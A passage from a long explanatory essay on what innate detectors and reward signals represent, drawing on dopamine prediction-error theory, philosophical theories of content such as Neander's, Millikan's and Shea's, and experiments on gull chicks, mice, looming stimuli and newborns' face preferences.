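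The same experiments suggest why evolution might not build many categories into a part of the brain that has to learn. When the researchers trained the digit network on pictures of clothes, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random connections. In another test, they compressed a network that recognised things such as cars and cats, and used parts of it to start a network that then learned to read house numbers. The rules for the first two layers, which normally detect simple visual features, helped. The rules for the last two layers, which are closer to the categories themselves, made learning slower than starting from scratch.

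### The reply from learning from scratch

People who think that the cortex learns from scratch can accept most of this. Training before birth is still training, and we can't infer from the genome's limit where in the brain its rules put inborn knowledge. In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes allows that inborn learning biases or retinal waves may explain the behaviour of Wood's chicks, but he suspects that the explanation is a brainstem circuit that doesn't learn.

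Byrnes's candidate is the optic tectum, the area where Ewert found the toad's prey cells. It contains a map of the visual field, and Byrnes supposes that each point on the map keeps a running estimate of whether something worth approaching is there. New visual information updates the estimates, and when part of the scene moves, the estimates move with it. So when the object goes behind a screen, the estimate at that place stays high for a while and the chick goes there. When a screen covers the object and slides away, the estimate slides with the screen. The circuit works well only in a world where things don't jump while hidden. It doesn't learn, so even thousands of such jumps wouldn't change it.

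Byrnes describes this as a hunch in a "quick sloppy blog post". It explains both of Wood's tests well, but it doesn't explain Chiandetti and Vallortigara's as easily. To choose the taller screen, a chick must compare the screen with the remembered size of the object, and a map of places worth approaching contains no sizes. It is also unclear why growing up with a visibly jumping object should impair a circuit that doesn't learn. Byrnes could reply that such chicks are worse at recognising their object, so they may be less interested in finding it. Wood and colleagues do report that chicks need to see smooth movement to develop normal object recognition.

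*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, gives more general support for his view. Chen and Macosko cite the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, as Asterisk's essay does, but they also point to the uniformity of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. In atlases of the mouse brain, these consist largely of the same few types repeated many times. They infer that what a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its input and its training. This uniformity also matters for the digit experiment, because the model's rules worked by giving every neuron its own label. A genome that builds a cortex out of nearly identical cells may not have enough labels to do the same there.

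But areas of cortex with the same cell types can still be wired differently. The finding that children's early connections predicted where they would later process words shows that the wiring varies across the cortex before much learning has happened. The atlases make detailed inborn concepts in the cortex less likely, but they don't rule out coarse ones.

### What an inborn concept would be about

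If chicks do hatch with a concept of an object, that would explain where the concept came from, but not why it is about objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes something a representation from what gives it its particular content. Both questions apply to inborn concepts as much as to learned ones.

Wood's chicks saw only pictures on a monitor during the experiment, never a solid object. If their inborn concept was about solid bodies, they were mistaken from the first day in applying it to the pictures, but if it was about any bounded patch that moves smoothly, they were right, at least while the patch was in view. This is the same dispute as the one about the gosling and the boot, and calling the concept inborn doesn't help settle it.

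Fodor saw that his inborn concepts needed a theory of content, and he proposed one. Crumpled paper sometimes triggers the concept CAT, but only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering CAT, paper would stop too, but cats could still trigger it if paper didn't. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence and concluded from it that CAT means *cat*.

Fodor's theory gives a less welcome answer for simple inborn detectors. A boot and a mother both set off the gosling's circuit because they are large and move. Neither effect depends on the other, and both depend on the circuit's response to large moving things. So Fodor, who rejected teleosemantics, seems committed to Neander's answer that the circuit represents something large and moving.

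Carey thought that a concept's content comes partly from what its analysers respond to and partly from its role in thinking. That role might help explain how a concept can be about a hidden object. A chick waiting beside a screen can't see its object, so whatever keeps it there is not simply about a cue in front of it. But Byrnes's proposal also predicts that the chick would wait there, with nothing more in its brain than a high estimate for that part of the map.

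## What a reward signal says, if it says anything

A chick presumably waits beside a screen because being near its object is rewarding. As with sweet tastes, the reward needn't have the same content as the signal that triggers it. It might mean "this is good for you" or "keep going", or it might mean nothing. Different detectors respond to different things, such as skittering objects or sugar, but rewards of every kind seem to affect learning in much the same way. That makes it harder to see how a reward could be specifically about a mother or a meal.

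### The reward prediction error

Much of the relevant research is on dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release. On the standard theory, these cells signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, gives the formula

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

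Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is how much reward the animal expected from the situation it was in, and V(next) is how much it expects from the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The brain then corrects V(now) by adding a fraction of δ to it, and this fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a squirt of juice. Let r = 1 for the juice, γ = 1 and the learning rate be 0.5, and start all estimates at zero. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is zero when it arrives. The first error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the tone to 0.5. The next time, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

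Meanwhile, a prediction error appears at the tone. The monkey can't predict when the tone will come, so it isn't expecting a reward just beforehand, and the tone raises that expectation.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If the juice doesn't come on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of the tone falls.

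In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings from monkeys' dopamine cells that fit this pattern. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about a philosophy paper with the same title, describes them. When juice came without warning, the cells fired in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned to expect juice after a light or a sound, the cells fired in a burst at the light or sound and didn't respond to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. The recordings count strongly against the popular idea that dopamine is simply pleasure, since the monkeys presumably still enjoyed juice that they expected. In their review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the theory that dopamine signals prediction errors among the most influential in neuroscience,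 though it is "not without controversy".

### Shea's argument

Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012) that reward prediction errors represent something about the brain's own representations. He calls a state a metarepresentation if whether it is correct depends partly on the *content* of another representation. The blog post illustrates the distinction with a price tag. Remarking that the price is lower than last week's is about the tag's content, whereas remarking that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content.

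On the second trial, the monkey's brain has an estimate of the reward that follows the tone, and the error when the juice arrives is 0.5. According to Shea, this error signal has two contents. It represents that the estimate differs from the current feedback, and by how much, and it instructs the brain to revise the estimate upwards in proportion. It is therefore one of Millikan's representations that both describe and direct. The monkey doesn't need a concept of an estimate for this, just as a bee doesn't need a concept of distance to signal distance by dancing.

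People usually regard metarepresentation as sophisticated, and researchers dispute whether many animals are capable of it. Yet rats, and perhaps even insects, have reward prediction errors. One might therefore look for a more modest reading, perhaps that the signal acts on the estimate without being about it. Shea considers ways of deflating his conclusion and discusses work by Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on metacognitive feelings. Carruthers gives the example of the systems that compete for attention, which control what enters working memory without representing that they do so. Shea's test excludes such cases, because he doesn't count a state as a metarepresentation just because it concerns another state. The error signal passes the test if its correctness depends on how high the estimate was.

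Occasions that produce an error of 0.5 have only the size of the gap between the estimate and the reward in common. This counts against another modest reading, that the signal is about the juice and means "more juice than usual". On the second trial the monkey gets exactly the usual amount and the error is still 0.5, so the signal would be false throughout learning, which is when it is most useful. Nor can it mean "the juice was worth more than 0.5", because the error would also be 0.5 if the estimate had been zero and the juice had been worth 0.5.

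Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Millikan's theory to prediction errors throughout the brain and reach a similar conclusion. For them, an error represents the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts, whereas for Shea it represents the discrepancy between an estimate and the feedback the brain receives. These discrepancies can differ. If an animal's estimate is about energy and a diet drink gives it sweet-tasting feedback, the error signal may represent the feedback correctly but misrepresent the drink.

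Shea's argument seems right about the error signal δ, but it leaves the reward r unexplained. When a gosling reaches the boot it imprinted on and its dopamine cells fire, δ is about how much reward the gosling expected. If anything in this process is about a mother, it must be either r, which goes into the calculation, or the estimate that comes out of it.

### Good for you

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a feeling, represents adaptive value. Natural selection made certain things rewarding, such as eating when hungry, because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Pleasure therefore carries information about adaptive value, and he thinks this information explains why the brain uses pleasure in learning and making decisions. On this view, the pleasure of a diet drink represents the drink as better for you than it is.

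Carruthers claims that his conclusion follows from any viable theory that bases content on information or function. But if we extended Neander's theory from perception to pleasure, the pleasure of a diet drink would mean only something like "sweet". His conclusion comes from applying Millikan's approach.

A different proposal treats rewards as evidence. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a talk given in May, compares a reward signal to the retinal signals that help us see how far away something is. The brain uses those signals to represent distance, not the retina itself. Similarly, rewards help the brain estimate what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, which is what the animal is really trying to achieve. This explains why someone who reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less without having another bite. It also explains why we wouldn't choose to spend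 our lives pressing a button that stimulated our reward circuits, since we would be creating misleading evidence.

De Font-Reaulx points out that the usual learning rule still works when rewards are only evidence of basic value, provided they are right on average. If basic value depended on healthy eating and the signal followed sugar, the animal's estimates would never settle on the right answer. An inborn reward can mislead in this clear sense. But he defines basic value only by its role in motivating the animal, and says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. We then need another reason to say that an animal whose rewards all follow sugar is really aiming at healthy eating.

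### Schroeder's theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder's theory doesn't require the reward signal to have content of its own. It is a theory of desire. Philosophers have often taken desire to be a disposition to bring something about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. The man doesn't seem to *want* the radios on.

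*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) sets out the alternative that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. On their view, to desire something for its own sake is for your brain to be organised so that representing it contributes to a reward signal, which then causes learning. In their example, Juan, who is new to dancing, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or more plausibly the approval it showed.

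The desire gets its content from whatever representation is connected to the reward signal, and Juan learned that representation. This account fits well with Byrnes's theory, in which thought assessors connect learned concepts to inborn reactions, but differs from Papineau's view that a desire is for what past selection favoured it for producing. A gosling that has imprinted on a boot wants to be near the boot because it represents the boot when the reward comes.

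But we still have to decide which representation is connected to the reward, and this brings back the problem of the cue. Pober imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Since they rewarded her, the theory seems to imply she had wanted frog legs all along. Its defenders can reply that she had always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs did. Homer, by contrast, remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The theory implies he didn't want it.

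Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer did want the bar and that Marge began to want frog legs only after she had tasted them. He therefore identifies desires with the reward system's expectations rather than with the rewards it registers on receipt. In the formula, this roughly means looking at V instead of r. The choice affects how we judge addicts, whose brains consistently overpredict how rewarding their drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction and not a desire, which they think can reduce an addict's responsibility, but their argument fails if expectations are desires.

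Pober's version is more plausible about Homer, and it makes the inborn reward less important to what a desire is about. On this version, the reward trains the expectation, but its later absence doesn't change what Homer wanted when he unwrapped the bar.

### Commands

Some philosophers think that pain and pleasure are more like orders than descriptions. Colin Klein defends this view of the sensory part of pain, but says he has no theory of why pain is unpleasant. Manolo Martínez proposes that the unpleasantness has the content "less of this!", where "this" can be the sensation. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward extend the idea to every pleasant or unpleasant feeling. They think a pleasant experience has the content "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" means the whole experience, including the command.

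This view is attractive because it explains how feelings can move us to act. You could know that your hand was being damaged and not care, but an order to stop the pain is already directed at action.

Reading the signal as an order also changes what could count as a mistake. Orders can be foolish or harmful, but they aren't true or false. If a gosling's comfort beside a boot has the content "more of this!", the gosling obeys by staying where it is, and nothing in the order is false. The order is also about the gosling's experience, not about a mother or a large moving thing.

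Carruthers's main objection is that the orders are unnecessary. He argues that since pleasure carries information about adaptive value, it must at least represent value, and that we can then explain learning and choice without orders. But an order can carry information without describing anything. If an officer shouts "Down!" only when the enemy is firing, his soldiers learn that they are under fire, but he has given an order. Carruthers also grants that a version with orders can fit what scientists know about learning, since an order may be more or less urgent than the brain predicted.

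His example of a gruesome accident is more damaging. People find such scenes horrible but can't help looking. The command "Less of me!" ought to make them look away, or not notice the scene at all, whereas a representation of something *bad* should attract attention, because bad things are worth knowing about. Something other than the unpleasantness might make people look, but there is evidence that negative feelings themselves help attract attention. Carruthers adds that pleasure seems to depend mainly on the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, not on the areas that plan actions, where he would expect to find commands. This is weaker evidence, since a command needn't come from the same brain area as the response to it.

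### A number without a meaning

It is also possible that a teaching signal has no content. Fertiliser makes a plant grow without telling it anything, and dopamine might change connections between brain cells in the same way. In the monkey example, we needed only the sizes of the errors to calculate what the monkey would learn, and did not have to assume that the errors meant anything.

Egan's *Content is pragmatic* supports this position with a general argument. Reviewing Shea's later book on representation, she concludes that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need content, which is only a helpful way of thinking about them. In his replies on *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea responds to the charge that content explains nothing on his account. In a reply to other critics, he says he relies on a characteristic pattern of explanation, in which correct representation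 explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails.

Suppose researchers stimulate a monkey's dopamine cells after a new tone, without giving it any juice. The value of the tone rises, and the monkey starts waiting for juice. Shea can say that the signal misrepresented the monkey's estimate as too low. Egan can reply that the stimulation raised the estimate, and that this is all we need to know. But to explain why the monkey waits for juice that never comes, we would naturally add that the estimate is now too high, which treats the estimate as being about juice. It is therefore harder to deny content to everything the signal trains than to deny it to the signal alone.

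One can take a similar view of pleasure. *Consciousness at sea* describes "hedonic" accounts, on which some experiences have a quality, pleasantness, that is good in itself. On such an account, a gosling could feel comfort beside a boot without the comfort representing anything.

Another argument that rewards have no content is based on the prediction-error formula. An error of 0.5 is the same signal whether it occurs at a squirt of juice or a mother's return, so it can't be about either. This argument assumes that the dopamine signal is only a single number.

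### Grape and tropical punch

Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, tested that assumption in rats. An odour showed each rat which of two wells to visit, where it received one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. The rats had no preference between the flavours, either in the task or when offered two bottles. During a session, the experimenters sometimes changed the number of drops and sometimes changed only the flavour, once for all three drops and once for a single drop. A change of flavour surprises the rat but makes the reward no better or worse, so according to the formula the error should be zero.

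The researchers recorded from 30 cells that they took to be dopamine cells. These fired more when extra drops came and less when drops were missing, as the standard theory predicts, but they also fired more when only the flavour changed. No single cell distinguished a change to grape from a change to punch, but a statistical program could identify the flavour the rat had just received from the pattern across all 30, beginning 175 milliseconds after the drop. The pattern carried information about the flavour only while the flavour was unexpected. The program succeeded only for drops whose flavour had changed, and by the last ten trials after a change it did no better than guessing.

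The researchers found something similar in brain scans of people who smelled sweet and savoury food odours that they rated as equally pleasant. When one odour unexpectedly replaced the other, a program could identify the new odour from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On later trials, when the odour was no longer a surprise, the program did no better than chance.

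None of this shows that the rest of the brain uses the information. Dopamine might only permit learning, while the areas that receive it determine what the animal learns. Stalnaker and colleagues cite an experiment that seems to favour this possibility. Researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine cells during a reward, and the rats learned to associate a cue with that reward's flavour, even though the stimulation presumably contained no information about flavour. But Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the reward was still affecting the dopamine cells through the senses and may have supplied the pattern that the stimulation lacked.

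Later work has strengthened the case that dopamine isn't only about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned to predict cues that had no value to them, in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. The release tracked errors in predicting these cues, and later tracked errors in predicting rewards too. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman had already proposed that dopamine signals errors in predicting both sensory features and rewards.

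These findings undermine the argument that the signal can't be about anything in particular because it is a single number. They don't refute Egan, since a pattern can carry information about flavour without having flavour as its content. They support Shea's general idea that the signal concerns a mismatch with what the brain expected, but he would have to extend his account from estimates of reward to other kinds of prediction.

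The rats' response to a change of flavour is awkward for Schroeder's theory. If something counts as a reward because it triggers the kind of learning that dopamine supports, the rats seem to have wanted the flavour to change, although they were indifferent between the flavours. Schroeder could insist that only learning about value counts, but then dopamine activity alone wouldn't show what an animal wants. Interpreting the signal as "More of this!" doesn't work well either, because the rats had no reason to want more of one flavour than of the other. An instruction to revise the prediction, like the one Shea describes, fits better.

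The dispute between Neander and Millikan remains open. Grape and tropical punch Kool-Aid taste different but presumably nourish a rat equally well, so the experiment can't show whether a reward is about a drink's taste or its energy.

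## Experiments that separate the cue from the thing it stood for

To find out what sets off an inborn detector, an experimenter has to separate things that normally occur together. In the nest, a chick sees a bill when a parent is there, often with food. If the chick also pecks at a painted stick when there is no parent or food, its pecking can't depend on either. Ewert did this kind of experiment on toads with strips of card, and other researchers have done it with birds, mice and newborn babies. These experiments measure a detector's tuning, meaning which features set it off and how strongly. Neander needs to know the tuning before she can say what a signal is about, but Millikan needs it much less because she asks what made the response useful.

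### Gull chicks and painted bills

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. According to *Families on the spot*, gull chicks start begging almost as soon as they hatch, by calling and pecking at their parents' bills, mostly at the patch. Biologists have suggested that the pecks prompt the parent to bring up food. In a 1950 study of what makes the chicks peck, the zoologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck held model heads in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. The number of pecks depended heavily on the colour of the patch and hardly at all on the colour or shape of the head.

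The chicks pecked more often at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a normal bill, even though the rod had no head attached. Biologists call such an exaggerated model a supernormal stimulus.

In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He attributed this to the experiment's design, because the chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than the others and had probably lost interest in it, and he adjusted the figures to compensate. According to Acronym Required (2009), a blog that summarises a historical essay by the biologist Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen never did the definitive experiment and extrapolated from several others. He was open about the adjustment at first, but according to a news report reproduced on Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the result as if it came from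 unmodified data.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment without the flaw, and the chicks did prefer red. Tinbergen was right, although his data hadn't shown it. But Delius and Thompson found in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* that the colours chicks prefer depend on brightness, so "red" is too simple a description of the tuning.

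It is less clear why chicks like the striped rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the preference suited the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill. A Cardiff University thesis, *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this idea on a closely related species and found little support for it. It did find some evidence that the rod appeals to the chicks' inborn tastes in food, since they chose food that shared its white stripes, red colour or thinness. But the experiments couldn't rule out that the preference is a useless by-product of how a chick's nervous system works.

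This matters for Neander's theory, on which a signal is about only what selection favoured the system for responding to. If the fondness for stripes is a by-product, stripes are not part of the signal's content, even though they help trigger it. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) similarly argues that tern chicks peck at moving things because of how eyes work in general, whereas their strong response to blue and their weak response to the pattern of a fish's tail fin could be adaptations to being fed. So even if a signal's content is a set of visible features, we can't identify that content just by listing what triggers the signal.

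The theories in earlier sections are compatible with everything the chick does when it meets the rod. They disagree about what its signal means, and so about whether it has made a mistake:

| Theory | What the chick's signal is about | Is the chick mistaken about the rod? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever sets it off, rods included | No, and it never could be |
| Neander | Something thin and red | No |
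| Millikan | Food to be had by pecking here | Yes |
| Papineau | A parent's bill, if pecking is specifically for making a parent bring up food | Yes |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing definite until the chick has learned new cues | No |
| Harnad | Nothing, because the chick doesn't combine symbols | No |

Experiments on what a signal responds to can change what Neander's theory implies the signal is about, but they don't give us a reason to prefer her theory to Millikan's. Suppose the chicks had ignored the rod and pecked only at complete heads. Neander would have concluded that the signal was about something gull-shaped. Millikan's answer would have stayed the same, because pecking would still have helped earlier chicks only when it got them fed.

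Neander's theory can also accommodate the fact that the rod gets more pecks than a bill. This fact seems to favour Millikan, because a signal that is strongest for something useless looks like an error. But part of Neander's theory concerns systems whose states form an ordered range. If stronger signals stand for thinner or redder things, a very strong signal is accurate for the rod, and the pecking is excessive only relative to what it will achieve.

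Byrnes isn't in the table because his theory gives inborn signals the job of training other circuits but doesn't specify what the signals are about. Gull chicks do learn quickly. In the Cardiff thesis, inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of things and soon adjusted their pecking with experience. In the 1960s, the biologist Jack Hailman found that newly hatched laughing gull chicks pecked as readily at a model of a herring gull's head as at a model of a laughing gull's, while chicks that had spent several days with their parents preferred the model of their own species.

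### The hawk and the goose

Lorenz and Tinbergen also tested birds with a cardboard silhouette that had outstretched wings, a short projection at one end and a long one at the other. When it moved short end first, it looked like a hawk, which has a short neck and a long tail. When it moved the other way, it looked like a goose. Tinbergen reported that young birds took alarm at the hawk and not at the goose. Since the cardboard was the same in both cases, the birds seemed to have an inborn ability to recognise the shape of a hawk in flight.

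An attempt to reproduce this in 1955 with Leghorn chickens failed. In 1961, the zoologist Wolfgang Schleidt tested geese, ducks and turkeys, and found that they feared the silhouette whichever way it moved and became less afraid with repetition. He also raised five turkeys indoors without windows, so they had never seen anything fly overhead. These birds showed no special fear of the hawk shape either.

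*The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) later reviewed the dispute and explained the original result by selective habituation. Habituation is the gradual loss of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. On this explanation, young birds begin by fearing almost anything that passes overhead. They lose their fear of geese and ducks, which pass often and do no harm, but continue to fear hawks because hawks are rare.

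Suppose, for illustration, that each harmless flight reduces a bird's alarm at that shape by 10 per cent. After 50 geese, its alarm at a goose is down to

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

of what it was, while after a single hawk its alarm at a hawk is still at 0.9. Anyone who tested this bird would see it ignore geese and panic at hawks, and might well credit it with an inborn image of a hawk. Tinbergen had suspected a similar effect in his gull chicks, which saw the red patch so often that they seemed to prefer black.

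The question may not be fully settled. In 1980, Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported that inexperienced ducklings' hearts responded differently to a hawk model than to a goose model. Some species might have an inborn preference too weak to show in the birds' behaviour.

Selective habituation works much like the process Byrnes sketches for children's fear of strangers. It lets a bird fear hawks in particular without an inborn detector for hawks. The inborn alarm could still be *about* hawks, though. On Millikan's theory, the alarm of a turkey that has never seen anything fly can still mean "predator overhead", because crouching or running helped earlier turkeys when a predator was overhead.

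Habituation may even give her some support. We naturally say that birds stop reacting to geese because those alarms were false. Neander would have to say that the alarms were accurate, since something was flying over, but that reacting to them wasted time the birds could have spent feeding. That is a good explanation too, although it makes the word "alarm" slightly misleading.

### Mice under an expanding disc

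Mice also have to avoid hawks and owls, and vision is the only sense that can warn them in time. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in the corner. A black disc appeared on the grey screen directly above the mouse. In a quarter of a second it grew from 2 degrees of the mouse's field of view, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, to 20 degrees. This repeated 15 times with half-second pauses.

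Most of the mice ran to the nest, and the rest froze. Three of the ten in this group started running within a quarter of a second, before the first disc had reached its full size. The mice responded the first time they saw the disc, so the response doesn't depend on having learned that such discs are dangerous.

Across 40 mice, fairly small changes to the display made a large difference. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew, a disc that darkened without growing, or a white disc that shrank, even though the shrinking disc also had a moving dark edge. A growing black disc beneath the floor had no effect. Mice fled quickly when the disc's edge moved at 35 degrees per second. The disc was ineffective at a tenth of that speed, and mice responded more slowly at ten times that speed.

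The response depends partly on circumstances. Yilmaz and Meister moved laboratories during their study, and found that mice housed at Harvard always ran and never froze, whereas those at Caltech did both. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* (2025) reports that three species of mice respond earlier and more vigorously when the light is as dim as a moonlit night than when the screen is lit like a cloudy day. In *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice exposed to visual threats*, Li (2026) finds that the threat, the available reward and the mouse's social rank jointly shape its defensive decisions. The signal evidently contributes to a decision rather than directly triggering an escape.

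The disc differs from the striped rod in that the rod really was thin and red, but nothing was approaching the mouse. The disc just grew on a stationary flat screen. Under Neander's means-end condition, the mouse's visual system responds to a spreading patch of darkness on the retina as a means of responding to something dark that is coming closer. Her theory therefore implies that the signal was wrong because nothing was approaching. Millikan's theory also implies that the signal was wrong, but because there was no predator.

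A dark ball swinging harmlessly towards a mouse would separate the two theories better. Something dark really would be approaching, so the signal would be accurate on Neander's theory but a false alarm on Millikan's.

Neander's reading assumes that the circuit does more than register an expanding dark patch. A dark hole also expands in a mouse's view when the mouse runs towards it for shelter. Zucca, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Visual loom caused by self-movement or object-movement elicits distinct responses*, report that the mouse's superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the toad's optic tectum, responds differently to expansion caused by the mouse's own movement than to expansion caused by an object's movement. This supports the idea that the response concerns things in the world, but not the idea that it concerns predators.

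Geometry limits how much the expansion could reveal about the object. If something of width L approaches at a constant speed v and will arrive in t seconds, it takes up an angle of

θ = 2 arctan(L / 2vt).

A hawk one metre across flying at 10 metres per second spans about 6 degrees of the visual field when it is one second away and about 23 degrees when it is a quarter of a second away. A ball 10 centimetres across moving at 1 metre per second spans the same angles at the same moments, because only the ratio of size to speed matters. A detector that relied on expansion alone couldn't distinguish them. *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice* (2020) points out that the discs in most experiments don't expand the way an approaching object does. They expand smoothly, which is less natural, and mice still flee.

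### Looming objects and the human midbrain

People have a superior colliculus too, and it seems to carry more than a crude warning. In *Human superior colliculus pathways represent the form and motion of looming objects*, Thieu, Sethi and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of people watching natural videos and controlled displays. Activity in the colliculus carried information about how an object was moving and what kind of object it was.

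Thieu and Kragel (2025) reported one such experiment in an earlier conference paper from the same group, *The human superior colliculus encodes looming- and object-related visual threat*. They showed 37 adults 91 clips of dogs, cats, frogs, spiders and dishes of food, some of which loomed towards the viewer. They ran the clips through two artificial neural networks, one trained to detect collisions and the other to recognise objects, and used each network's output to predict activity in the colliculus. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.08 for the collision network and 0.12 for the object network. Using the part of the activity that the object network predicted, a program picked the right category out of five 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

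These correlations are small, as one might expect from scans of a tiny structure deep in the brain, but they held in people whose data the researchers hadn't used to fit the models. Both kinds of signal were also related to how much fear people reported.

The participants were adults who had known for decades what spiders are, so the results don't show that people are born with a midbrain detector for them. The object signals also correlated more strongly than the looming signals with activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region of the cortex that helps recognise objects. Thieu and Kragel suggest that information about objects may reach the colliculus from the cortex. If so, learned categories can influence a structure that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem, as his theory requires, but the scans don't show whether thought assessors carry the information.

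There is better evidence that the response to looming starts early. *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion* (Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple collision-detection network predicted when infants would blink defensively. Researchers disagree about how automatic the response is in adults. *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness* (2024) supports automatic detection, while *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity* reports that the upper layers of the colliculus distinguish a collision from a near miss only when people attend to the approaching object.

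### Newborns and faces

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. They moved head-shaped boards slowly past each baby and measured how far the baby turned its eyes and head to follow. One board had a simple drawing of a face, two had the same features in scrambled positions, and one was blank. The babies followed the face furthest.

Many psychologists found this hard to believe. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with babies in their first hour of life and again found that the babies followed a face further than a scrambled one. The team also found that this preference faded in the second month, which is odd if babies are simply getting better at recognising faces.

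John Morton and Johnson explained both findings with a two-process theory. The first process, Conspec, is present at birth and makes babies look at anything arranged roughly like a face, such as three dark blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth. The second, Conlern, learns about particular faces from what the baby looks at. Conspec needn't be accurate, because almost everything in a baby's surroundings with that arrangement is a face. As the cortex matures and takes over, the early tracking response disappears. The theory includes an early version of Byrnes's idea that a crude inborn detector can supply examples to a better learner.

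Morton and Johnson thought that Conspec probably depended on the superior colliculus and other structures below the cortex. Recordings from adult monkeys make this less certain, though newborn babies may differ. Gongchen Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that the quick preference for faces in the monkey colliculus depends on visual cortex. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis note in a 2026 abstract, *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, that despite the prominence of the idea, there had been no direct evidence from neurons that the colliculus processes facial expressions.

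In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion proposed a simpler explanation of the babies' preference. A face has more features in its upper half, since it has two eyes and only one mouth. The researchers showed newborns photographs of faces with the features moved around. The babies preferred arrangements with more features at the top, and didn't prefer a normal face to a scrambled one that was equally top-heavy. Newborns may therefore have a general preference for top-heavy patterns rather than an inborn template for faces.

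A bias towards top-heavy patterns cannot easily explain the results of an experiment that Teresa Farroni and colleagues published in 2005. Newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when its features were dark on a light background, but not when they were light on dark, even though both patterns were equally top-heavy. The preference returned when the researchers put a dark spot inside each light feature, like a pupil in the white of an eye. The bias may be part of the explanation, but the detector also seems to respond to contrasts typical of real faces.

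On Neander's theory, the content of the newborn's signal depends on who is right in this dispute. The signal is about something top-heavy if Macchi Cassia and her colleagues are right, or about something more like a pattern of dark patches on a lighter surface if Farroni and her colleagues are. Either way, a baby that follows a painted board may not be making a mistake.

Millikan could say that the signal is about a person's face in both cases if selection favoured the response because it led newborns to look at faces. The experiments don't establish that selection did so. If newborns prefer top-heavy patterns only because of how their eyes and brains handle the upper part of a scene, and selection never favoured the preference for directing them to people, then the signal isn't about faces on her theory either, even if it reliably leads babies to look at them.

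## Experiments on whether an inborn drive attaches to a learned object

After several days with their parents, laughing gull chicks preferred to peck at a model of their own species, so something they had learned was now helping to control an inborn reaction. An inborn drive, such as hunger or attachment, might always follow its original cue, or it might shift to a stand-in that the animal has learned to recognise because it went with the cue. It might also follow the object itself, at least in the sense that the animal would abandon a stand-in that stopped going with the real thing. Experimenters can test these possibilities by removing the original cue, or making it misleading, and seeing what the animal goes for.

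### A stuffed hen and a red box

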